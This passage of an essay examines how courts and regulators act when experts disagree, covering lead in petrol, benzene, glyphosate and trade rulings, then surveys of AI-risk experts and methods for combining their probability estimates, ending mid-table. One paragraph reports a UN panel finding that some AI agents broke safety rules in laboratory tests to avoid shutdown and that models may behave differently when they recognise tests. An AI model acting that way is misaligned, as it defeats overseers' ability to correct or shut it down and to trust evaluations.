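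The agency's own choices also affect the number of closures. Engineers designed the barrier against tides, but the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* describes how, over the past few decades, the agency has also closed it to reduce river flooding further west. The oceanographer Ivan Haigh, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, thinks the barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if this continued. He was fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and eventually raised London's walls. A rising number of closures could therefore mean that the sea is rising faster, that the agency is using the barrier for other purposes, or both. Reviewers have to separate these causes before they decide what the trigger means.

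### When a measure is hard to revise

People in west London now depend on the barrier for protection from river floods, a use nobody originally planned. The agency intends to stop closing it for the smaller ones, but residents have bought houses and opened businesses with that protection in place, and they will reasonably object. Most measures gain supporters in this way, even those meant to be temporary. Farmers buy equipment to suit a licensed weedkiller, and companies that invest in a substitute for a banned chemical lose money if the ban ends. The ozone treaty had the same effect. Manufacturers replaced CFCs largely with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut those until 2016. A review clause is more credible if the people who would lose from a change know about the clause before they invest.

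Revising a policy later also cannot quickly undo some kinds of harm. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and the 2022 scientific assessment under the treaty projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level only around 2066. With pesticides, the evidence may come too late. If a cancer takes 20 years to develop, a review after ten years will find few extra cases even if the product is dangerous. The epidemiologists would take this as support for their view, and the toxicologists would say that it proves nothing yet. A regulator could use an earlier sign as the trigger, such as DNA damage in the blood of people who spray. But IARC and the EU's assessors already disagreed about how much such evidence shows, so the two camps would probably argue about the trigger as they now do about the licence.

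Delay can also do permanent damage. A patient who dies while regulators wait for a better drug trial can't benefit from the drug's later approval, and a farm that fails during a temporary ban doesn't reopen when the ban ends. Because a ban ends the exposure that epidemiologists would study, a regulator that wants to keep learning has to let some use continue or pay for experiments, and tell the people involved.

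Finally, a measure that everyone can accept may be one that nobody thinks adequate. Suppose the regulator offers to approve the pesticide with a warning label. The loss is 90 if the product is harmful and 0.5 if it isn't. The epidemiologists expect a loss of 1.4 from the label, close to the 1 they expect from plain approval, so they don't mind it. The toxicologists prefer the label to no label, but they expect a loss of 36 from it, more than twice the 15 they expect from restriction. The pharmacologists expect 9.5 from the label and 7.5 from restriction. All three groups could agree that the label is better than continued deadlock, though none of them considers it the best choice.

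The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone also accepted a weak measure, but they had already set a date to review it, and a two-thirds majority could strengthen it. The toxicologists would have a much better reason to sign if the pesticide's label came with a study, a review date and a restriction that would take effect unless the regulator decided otherwise.

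## What the law lets authorities do when experts disagree

A manufacturer will probably sue a regulator that restricts its pesticide on disputed evidence, and an environmental group may sue one that approves it. Judges can't settle the toxicology themselves, so they mostly ask how much evidence the legislature wanted the regulator to have before acting, and whether the regulator has explained its choice. Courts have disagreed about how much evidence is enough, but they rarely require consensus.

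### Acting before there is proof

American refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 because it makes engines more efficient. In 1970 Congress authorised the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Both sides accepted that lead is poisonous in high concentrations and that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. They disagreed about how much of that airborne lead reached people's blood, since everyone also took in lead from food and some children ate flakes of old paint. EPA spent almost three years revising its case, until an environmental group won a court order giving EPA 30 days to decide. In November 1973 the agency told refiners to cut lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

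The manufacturers sued, and at first they won. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a panel of judges held that EPA needed facts showing that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount seriously threatened the health of a substantial part of the population. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if the town comes through unharmed, so Congress must have wanted EPA to act before the harm happened. Either a small chance of great harm or a large chance of lesser harm could count as danger. Where the evidence conflicted because it was at the frontier of knowledge, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof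 of cause and effect".

The evidence was the same in both rulings, fourteen months apart, but the judges read the words "will endanger" differently. Later evidence supported Wright. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol dropped, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

Two judges in Wright's majority disagreed about how courts should handle such cases. David Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate" judges to assess scientific evidence, and wanted them to check instead that agencies followed open procedures. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing these decisions, so they had to learn enough science to do it.

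In 1980 the Supreme Court restricted regulators' power to act before the evidence is settled. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reasoned that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is known to be safe, so it set limits as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but there was little evidence about doses below 10 parts per million. The Court struck down the new limit five to four, with no majority opinion.

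Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that before OSHA could set a new limit, it had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk and that the new one would reduce it. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, he required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though the agency needed nothing like scientific certainty, according to the U.S. Supreme Court syllabus. OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

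Stevens's test is harder to apply when experts are divided. Suppose there is a 17 per cent chance that the pesticide in the earlier example is harmful, in which case it would kill one worker in a hundred. The average risk to a worker is then 1.7 in a thousand, which is above the figure Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant, but there is an 83 per cent chance that the pesticide kills nobody. A regulator who must show that the risk is "more likely than not" significant meets the test if "risk" means the average over what the experts believe, but does not if it means the true rate, which is probably zero. The permission to make cautious assumptions seems to support using the average, since it lets the agency follow the more worried scientists, but the opinion doesn't settle the point.

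In practice, the test has not required perfect studies. Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* describes a later case about ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals use to sterilise equipment. The court accepted OSHA's finding of significant risk because the evidence as a whole supported it, even though individual studies may have been flawed. In 1987 OSHA readopted the 1 part per million limit for benzene, this time with numerical estimates of the risk, and that limit survived.

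### Whose experts a court will follow

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would never leak. The Commission had admitted that it was uncertain about this, and had offset the assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere, such as that all the gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository. The justices held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. They ruled on whether the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, not on whether the assumption was too optimistic, as changes in the seepage estimates at Yucca Mountain may suggest it was.

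*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) comes closest to a general rule for divided experts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the "reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon when a memorandum from state fish biologists and a federal soil survey suggested that the dam would harm fishing more than the Corps had predicted. The Corps studied both documents and decided that they did not justify a new environmental report, and the Court upheld that decision.

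Even when courts defer to an agency on the science, the agency must explain its decision. In the same year as *Baltimore Gas*, the Court ruled against the government for dropping, without adequate reasons, a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency has to look at the relevant data and explain how the facts it found support its choice.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, ending a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still expressly leave a question to an agency. In 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Court again told judges to defer to agencies on technical matters.

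The *Ethyl* judges gave "great deference" to EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". A court today would interpret those words itself, though Wright's argument from their ordinary meaning would probably still persuade it. The court would defer to EPA about how much lead gets into children's blood. For the pesticide, the agency's scientists would decide whether the chance of harm is 17 per cent, and judges would decide whether a chance of that size can count as a significant risk. Agencies that used to blend the legal and scientific questions now have a reason to separate them.

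### Precaution with conditions

Article 7 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, lets authorities take provisional measures when they identify a possible harm to health but remain uncertain about it. These measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. This is one version of the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a danger before anyone has proved it.

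Two judgments from the same year show its limits. The first concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make a related hospital drug useless. EU governments banned the antibiotic in 1998, even though the EU's committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld the ban. It ruled that the authorities could not act on conjecture, but did not have to wait for people to fall ill. They could also reject their committee's advice, as long as they gave reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question".

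In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), by contrast, the court annulled a European Commission order that took several slimming drugs off the market. The Commission had issued the order because doctors had come to believe that such drugs should work over the long term. The court annulled it mainly because the Commission had no power to make it, but added that it would have failed anyway because the doctors' new consensus did not rest on any new data about the drugs. New data that raised serious doubts would have justified a withdrawal even without a consensus. The court also required expert committees to explain any clear departure from the main scientific reports.

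Article 30 of the food law similarly requires EFSA to watch for disagreements with other bodies that do similar work and to share information with them. If the other body is an EU agency, an EU scientific committee or a national authority, the two must either resolve a serious divergence or publish a joint document that sets out the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. This is the closest the law comes to the plural advice that Andy Stirling recommends. But IARC belongs to the World Health Organization, so it and EFSA did not have to write such a document about glyphosate.

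EU judges now look closely at the reasons authorities give for their decisions, as a December 2025 judgment on the insecticide cypermethrin shows (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case Law Digest*, 2026). EFSA had identified four critical areas of concern, including a high risk to insects that farmers do not mean to kill and a lack of evidence that the batches used in safety tests matched the product on sale. The member state that prepared the first assessment thought it could resolve the doubts about the batches, and the Commission renewed the approval in 2021 with extra conditions.

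The court accepted that the Commission has broad discretion when two official assessments differ, and that judges should look only for procedural mistakes, wrong facts, obvious errors, abuse of power and missing reasons. The Commission still lost on several points. Nobody had explained why the member state's view should prevail over EFSA's. Neither assessor had examined the product's long-term safety, and the Commission had inferred from this that it was safe over the long term. The court replied that nobody may presume a pesticide harmless, even one already on the market. In another case, the Commission followed EFSA's advice and refused to renew the insecticide chlorpyrifos-methyl, and the EU judges dismissed the makers' challenge, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release.

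### Minority opinion in trade law

A country that bans a food for health reasons may also have to defend the ban to its trading partners. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires such a ban to rest on a risk assessment. Sarewitz blamed this rule for hiding Europeans' other objections to modified crops. In the 1990s the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled in 1998 that governments usually follow mainstream science but may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources".

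The EU still lost the case. Its best evidence was the scientist George Lucier's estimate that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating beef treated with oestrogens. Stevens had left a risk of that size undecided, since it lies between one in a thousand and one in a billion. But the tribunal noted that Lucier had not based the figure on his own studies of hormone residues in meat. It also ruled that the precautionary principle did not excuse the EU from assessing the risk. The United States was then allowed to put retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year.

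In a follow-up case in 2008, the tribunal explained that a government may rely on a minority scientific view if the view comes from a qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as reputable science, and if the government's conclusion follows coherently from it. The tribunal also criticised the lower panel for consulting two experts who had helped write the international assessments that the EU was disputing.

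Governments can't avoid these demands just by pointing to scientific controversy. The agreement allows provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but in 2003, in a dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the tribunal distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty. In the 2008 hormone ruling, it added that a scientific controversy does not by itself make the evidence insufficient. A government faced with two well-studied but incompatible positions therefore needs a risk assessment that justifies relying on one of them. In December 2024, a panel under the North American trade agreement ruled against Mexico's limits on genetically modified maize in food because Mexico had not based them on a proper assessment. World trade rulings carry less weight than they did because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

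### Glyphosate before the judges

Because IARC ignores dose, it could give glyphosate and red meat the same label in 2015 without implying that they are equally dangerous. EFSA was advising on a licence, so it also had to estimate how much glyphosate people could safely consume. In November 2015 it set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. A person can accept IARC's label and still think that the traces of glyphosate in bread are harmless. EFSA also rejected the label itself, though one member state's experts dissented.

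The legal consequences of a hazard label also vary. If the EU's own classification of glyphosate had matched IARC's, EU law would have barred the herbicide almost regardless of dose. Under American pesticide law, regulators decide whether a risk is unreasonable given the costs and benefits of using the product, so the same finding would be only one consideration. California added glyphosate to its list of carcinogens in 2017 on the basis of IARC's label alone, and the listing would have required a warning to consumers.

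European judges have dealt mostly with access and procedure. In 2019 the General Court ordered EFSA to release unpublished cancer studies on glyphosate that it had withheld to protect the manufacturers, and the EU then changed its law so that such studies become public early in an assessment. The Commission's 2023 renewal of glyphosate was easier to defend than its decision on cypermethrin, because EFSA reported gaps in the glyphosate data but no critical area of concern. Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice* reports that the Commission refused in June 2024 to reconsider the renewal. A coalition of six environmental groups took the matter to court, according to *Next step* by PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides and is one of the six.

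The judges have also limited authorities' ability to delay decisions. Their November 2025 ruling on extending glyphosate's approval also covered boscalid, a pesticide whose approval the Commission had extended five times, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*.

Member states can still refuse individual products. PAN Europe's *Administrative court of Toulouse confirms ban on glyphosate products* reports that one national ban survived, and that attempts by Luxembourg and Austria failed because the countries used the wrong legal basis.

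In the United States, juries have also ruled on whether Roundup causes cancer. Edwin Hardeman, who blamed the herbicide for his lymphoma, won $25 million in 2019, and the Supreme Court let the award stand in June 2022. The federal government first supported Monsanto in that case, then argued that states may require warnings about chronic risks such as cancer. It changed its position partly because the presidency had changed hands (Capital Press, *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*). By 2026 the government had returned to Monsanto's side (WDIY, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, 2026).

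The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) largely ended lawsuits over warnings missing from pesticide labels. John Durnell had used Roundup for about twenty years and developed lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no warning. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, reasoned that a manufacturer must use the label EPA approved, so a state cannot penalise it for leaving out a warning. EPA had reviewed glyphosate again after IARC's classification and kept its position. Anyone with new evidence can petition the agency and go to court if it refuses, and a state may still ban the product. Durnell cited *Loper Bright* to argue that EPA had exceeded its powers, but Kavanaugh answered that Congress had expressly told EPA to judge labels.

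In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that the Missouri claim only repeated the federal duty to give adequate warnings. She pointed out that EPA had never issued a regulation on when a label must mention cancer. The majority treated the approval of one label as settling the matter, even though there was no general rule for scientists to dispute.

In *NRDC v. USEPA* (2022), a federal appeals court set aside EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, a ruling that *Durnell* mentions only in a citation. The judges found that EPA had not followed its own guidelines when it discounted evidence of tumours. The agency's conclusion may be right, but it had not adequately answered the contrary evidence. It is now reviewing glyphosate again, under pressure from allies of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to Balls & Strikes. The law firm alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's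 Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* predicts more scrutiny of such reviews because much now depends on them.

### What a good file can and cannot do

Judges ask for a qualified source, written reasons, an answer to the strongest contrary evidence, and some way to challenge the decision later, rather than consensus. These requirements do not determine which experts a regulator should believe. In the pesticide example, a regulator could cite the epidemiologists to approve the product or the toxicologists to ban it. Under *Marsh*, either decision might be upheld if a statute allowed it and the regulator explained why it had rejected the other estimates.

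Critics say that this rewards good drafting. When a court annuls a decision for lack of reasons, the authority can often adopt it again with better ones. After the cypermethrin judgment the Commission issued a new decision in July 2026, and PAN Europe accuses it of ignoring the ruling in *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner made a related charge in 1995, arguing that American agencies present policy choices as scientific findings, partly because judges defer to science. She called this the "science charade". Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, counted her article among the decade's most significant on environmental regulation, although he was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council. If she is right, the courts encourage agencies to hide the judgments about acceptable error that Rudner wanted scientists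 to examine.

A good evidence file is also expensive to compile. Manufacturers fund most studies of their own products, while farm workers rarely fund any. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority in *Durnell*, complained in a separate opinion that the approval process favours big companies that can commission such research.

Lawsuits sometimes uncover evidence missing from an agency's file. Internal emails from the Roundup cases suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write an influential review, published in 2000 under other scientists' names, that found glyphosate safe. The journal retracted the review in 2025. After *Durnell*, fewer plaintiffs will get far enough to demand such documents.

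The same tests can stop a regulator from acting even when experts largely agree. In 1989 OSHA set or tightened limits for 428 workplace chemicals in a single rule. An appeals court threw out all of them in 1992 because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each one, and most of OSHA's limits still date from around 1970. Also in 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos. Hardly anyone doubted that asbestos causes cancer, but in 1991 another court overturned most of the ban because EPA had not adequately considered less burdensome measures. The agency did not ban the remaining uses of the main type of asbestos until 2024.

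Disagreement among experts can be a reason to forbid a measure. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that California could not make companies put its cancer warning on glyphosate. The state can require businesses to print uncontroversial facts, but most regulators disputed the warning's claim. The judges rejected even a version that described the disagreement between IARC and EPA.

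These demands sometimes improve decisions. EPA's scientists rewrote their case against leaded petrol twice before the final rule, and the last version discussed the studies on both sides. OSHA's second benzene rule was better than its first, although workers waited nine years for it. But a regulator usually needs much more documentation to change the rules than to leave them alone, and American judges rarely force an agency to begin a new regulation. So disagreement among experts tends to help whoever benefits from the existing rules.

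## What AI experts disagree about and how official reports present it

A government deciding whether to restrict frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has much less evidence than a pesticide regulator, who can consult decades of animal studies and health records. There is no record from which to estimate the rate of the outcomes that worry people most, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. Officials therefore depend largely on expert judgment, and some experts put the danger hundreds of times higher than others do.

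### How far apart the estimates are

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, reported on a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. Both groups estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something close to it, by 2100. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites estimates of 25 per cent for the concerned group and 0.1 per cent for the sceptics.

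*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that months of structured discussion between the concerned group and the sceptics produced little convergence. According to Lohn, the concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. So the groups disagreed partly about what should count as evidence, which makes it harder to find evidence that would persuade both.

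The institute looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. It expected one of the best to close about 1 percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The two groups were closer when it asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, with medians of 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things might go wrong and how badly.

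Estimates also depend on who is asked. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in prediction contests) gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI specialists gave about 3 per cent. An official can find either figure quoted as the tournament's result.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the experts surveyed, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163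 people rated each one.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, then assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks.

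| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10 per cent. All 24 stayed above 5 per cent even with practical measures.

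These figures are far higher than the sceptics' 0.1 per cent, but they mostly estimate something different. Losing $100 billion to cybercrime would count as a catastrophe here, though humanity would recover. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. Because the thresholds differ, an expert could give 20 per cent in one survey and 0.1 per cent in the other without contradicting themselves.

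The choice of participants probably raised the figures too. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and people who agree to fill in a long survey about AI risk may worry more about it than those who ignore the invitation. Each expert also rated the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

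An average also does not show how divided the experts were. The 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, measures the uncertainty in the average, not the range of opinion. The average would be 21.5 per cent if every expert had given that figure, or if four-fifths had said 5 per cent and the rest 87.5 per cent. The real answers were somewhere in between. Saeri and colleagues write that experts diverged sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe, and they set no test of consensus for severity.

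They did set a threshold for consensus on two other questions: who is most exposed to each risk, and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90 per cent of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent had to match it exactly. The experts agreed most often on extreme ratings. They reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". For most risks they agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI bear a high responsibility, and they gave governments and regulators a similar level of responsibility.

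The experts agreed much less about which risks to worry about first. Each named three top concerns, so if the choices had been spread evenly, every risk would have been on 12.5 per cent of the lists. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on 26.8 per cent. A minister could fairly say that experts want AI developers held responsible, but could not name one danger that most of them put in their top three.

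### Facts, forecasts, causes and values

Koçak and colleagues examined the arguments behind such opinions in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several AI language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and to classify each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

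The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for premises that could not both be true. Koçak and colleagues call a difference a "root" if it would remain after the pair's other differences were resolved. The table shows what the root differences were about in three debates. Most of the small remainder were about definitions. The figure for values in the last column counts all differences, not only roots.

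| Type of difference | Human extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether anyone would get a second chance after a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, with good AI systems blocking the harmful ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more while rewriting itself.

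Eugenia Kuyda, who built a companion chatbot, argues that AI companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements but thinks human company is better, so a larger trial showing a larger effect wouldn't resolve his objection. On jobs, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many of them. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without government help, which is a question about causes, and about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action, which is a question of values.

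Koçak and colleagues think that evidence can narrow disagreements about facts, forecasts and causes, while disagreements about definitions and values need translation or negotiation. This is right in principle, but the evidence may come too late for a government. A forecast about 2035 can't be checked until 2035. Researchers can test a claim about causes on today's systems, but Yampolskiy could reply that a much more capable system would behave differently, and nobody can safely run that experiment. Disagreements about definitions are the easiest to resolve. If every survey used the same threshold for catastrophe, part of the gap between the Delphi panel and the tournaments would disappear immediately.

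The study drew on podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to fill in at least one unspoken premise for 76 per cent of the conclusions. The results on human relationships come from few speakers, so the larger role of values there could be due to chance. The researchers also sorted conclusions by whether they were hopeful or gloomy about AI's effects, so their method is better at finding disputes about what AI will do than disputes about how much people should give up to prevent a small chance of disaster. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, could both abhor extinction and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent a small chance of it.

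Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about values when they asked who should act. They consider disputes about who is exposed to a risk largely factual, and disputes about responsibility largely normative. One dispute about responsibility is whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm done by AI systems that other firms run on it. Better data won't settle that question, and a regulator has to answer it when it writes a rule.

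### What the events of 2026 can settle

AI improved quickly while these studies were under way. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, records that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. In spring 2026, models that developers had not released to the public found security flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

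It is harder to say how much this changed experts' minds. Saeri and colleagues collected their last answers in November 2025, and the podcast episodes end in March 2026. Rapid gains are evidence against slow progress, so they could change views on whether safety measures can keep up, but they reveal little about whether a serious failure would be recoverable. The security flaws can support both sides. Developers gave the new models to defenders first, which is the sort of countermeasure LeCun expects, but an attacker with the same model could have used the flaws before anyone fixed them.

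Economists would probably still disagree about how the labour market would absorb AI even if they all came to expect rapid progress. The UN panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters. The economists' median forecast for growth in American productivity was 1.2 per cent a year, rising to about 2 per cent if AI advances rapidly. The vast majority of the disagreement in the survey remained when people imagined the same rate of progress.

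The panel now reports part of one forecast as fact, based on incidents. It wrote in its executive summary that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, already violate instructions in some cases, and that some broke safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. People who doubted that AI systems would ever behave like this were wrong, but they can still doubt that a system's behavior in a contrived test tells us much about how the same system would behave when used in a bank.

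Both sides can use weaknesses in the tests to discount results they dislike. The panel warns that a model may have memorised the answers to a public test, so a high score may overstate its ability. It also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a reassuring result may understate the danger. A sceptic can cite the warning about memorised answers, a worried researcher can cite the warning about models that recognise tests, and both would be citing sound research. This is what Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity", in which a large body of facts gives every side evidence for its position, and it has appeared in AI after only a few years of study.

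### What 25 per cent can mean

Lohn thinks some of the disagreement comes from asking experts for a single probability. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Because one of the three visible sides has a star, someone might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the three hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

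Lohn borrows from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics in which the 1/6 is the Belief in a star, or the strength of the evidence for it. The 4/6 is its Plausibility, which is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Lohn suggests writing an expert's view of an AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two turns them back into a probability, which is 1/3 for the star.

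The concerned group's 25 per cent can stand for very different triplets. In [0.25, 0.75, 0] the expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is three to one against catastrophe, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. In [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] the expert has almost no evidence. The ratio is still three to one, so the probability is 25 per cent, but Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997.

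An official would want to know which triplet the expert meant. Suppose a government has decided to restrict a type of model if the chance of catastrophe is above 5 per cent. With the well-informed triplet, both Belief and Plausibility are above 5 per cent. With the ignorant triplet, Belief is far below it and Plausibility far above, so the official has to decide how to act when almost nobody knows anything about the risk. She might reasonably pay for research before deciding.

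The two groups could even agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe. Lohn gives the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Belief is 0.0005 in both, but they yield 0.1 and 25 per cent. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this. Their reasons suggest they didn't, and nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

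Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions take almost no extra effort and would make experts separate what they know from what they are guessing. Lohn also expects that large Plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy. Such figures need care, because anything that nobody has studied, including a danger that doesn't exist, has a Plausibility close to 1.

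### Combining a worried expert with a sceptic

An official might still want one figure from an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and another who puts it at 0.1 per cent. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such views, starts by multiplying them. If neither expert admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.999, 0]. Multiplying gives 0.25 × 0.001, or 0.00025, for catastrophe and 0.75 × 0.999, or 0.74925, for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.2505 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the other two figures by their sum, 0.7495, so the combined chance of catastrophe is 0.00033, or about one in 3,000.

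That is a third of the sceptic's own estimate, even though the other expert is more worried. If ten experts each said 25 per cent, the rule would put the chance at about one in 59,000, and each additional worried expert would lower it further.

As with the three reports on the pesticide, multiplying opinions makes sense only if each expert brings separate evidence, and AI experts mostly read the same papers. The result also depends on how likely everyone thought the outcome was before seeing the evidence. Dempster's rule in effect assumes even odds, so it treats an estimate of 25 per cent as evidence against catastrophe, but few people start out thinking AI is as likely as not to destroy humanity.

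Lohn says that Dempster's rule suits independent assessments. Ronald Yager's variant keeps the conflict between assessments and counts it as ignorance. The brief's appendix suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. This method extends the geometric pool from the pesticide example to all three numbers in a triplet. The table applies each method to the same two experts.

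| Treatment of the two opinions | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| No ignorance, Dempster's rule | 0.00033 | 0.00033 |
| No ignorance, Yager's rule | 0.00025 | 0.25 |
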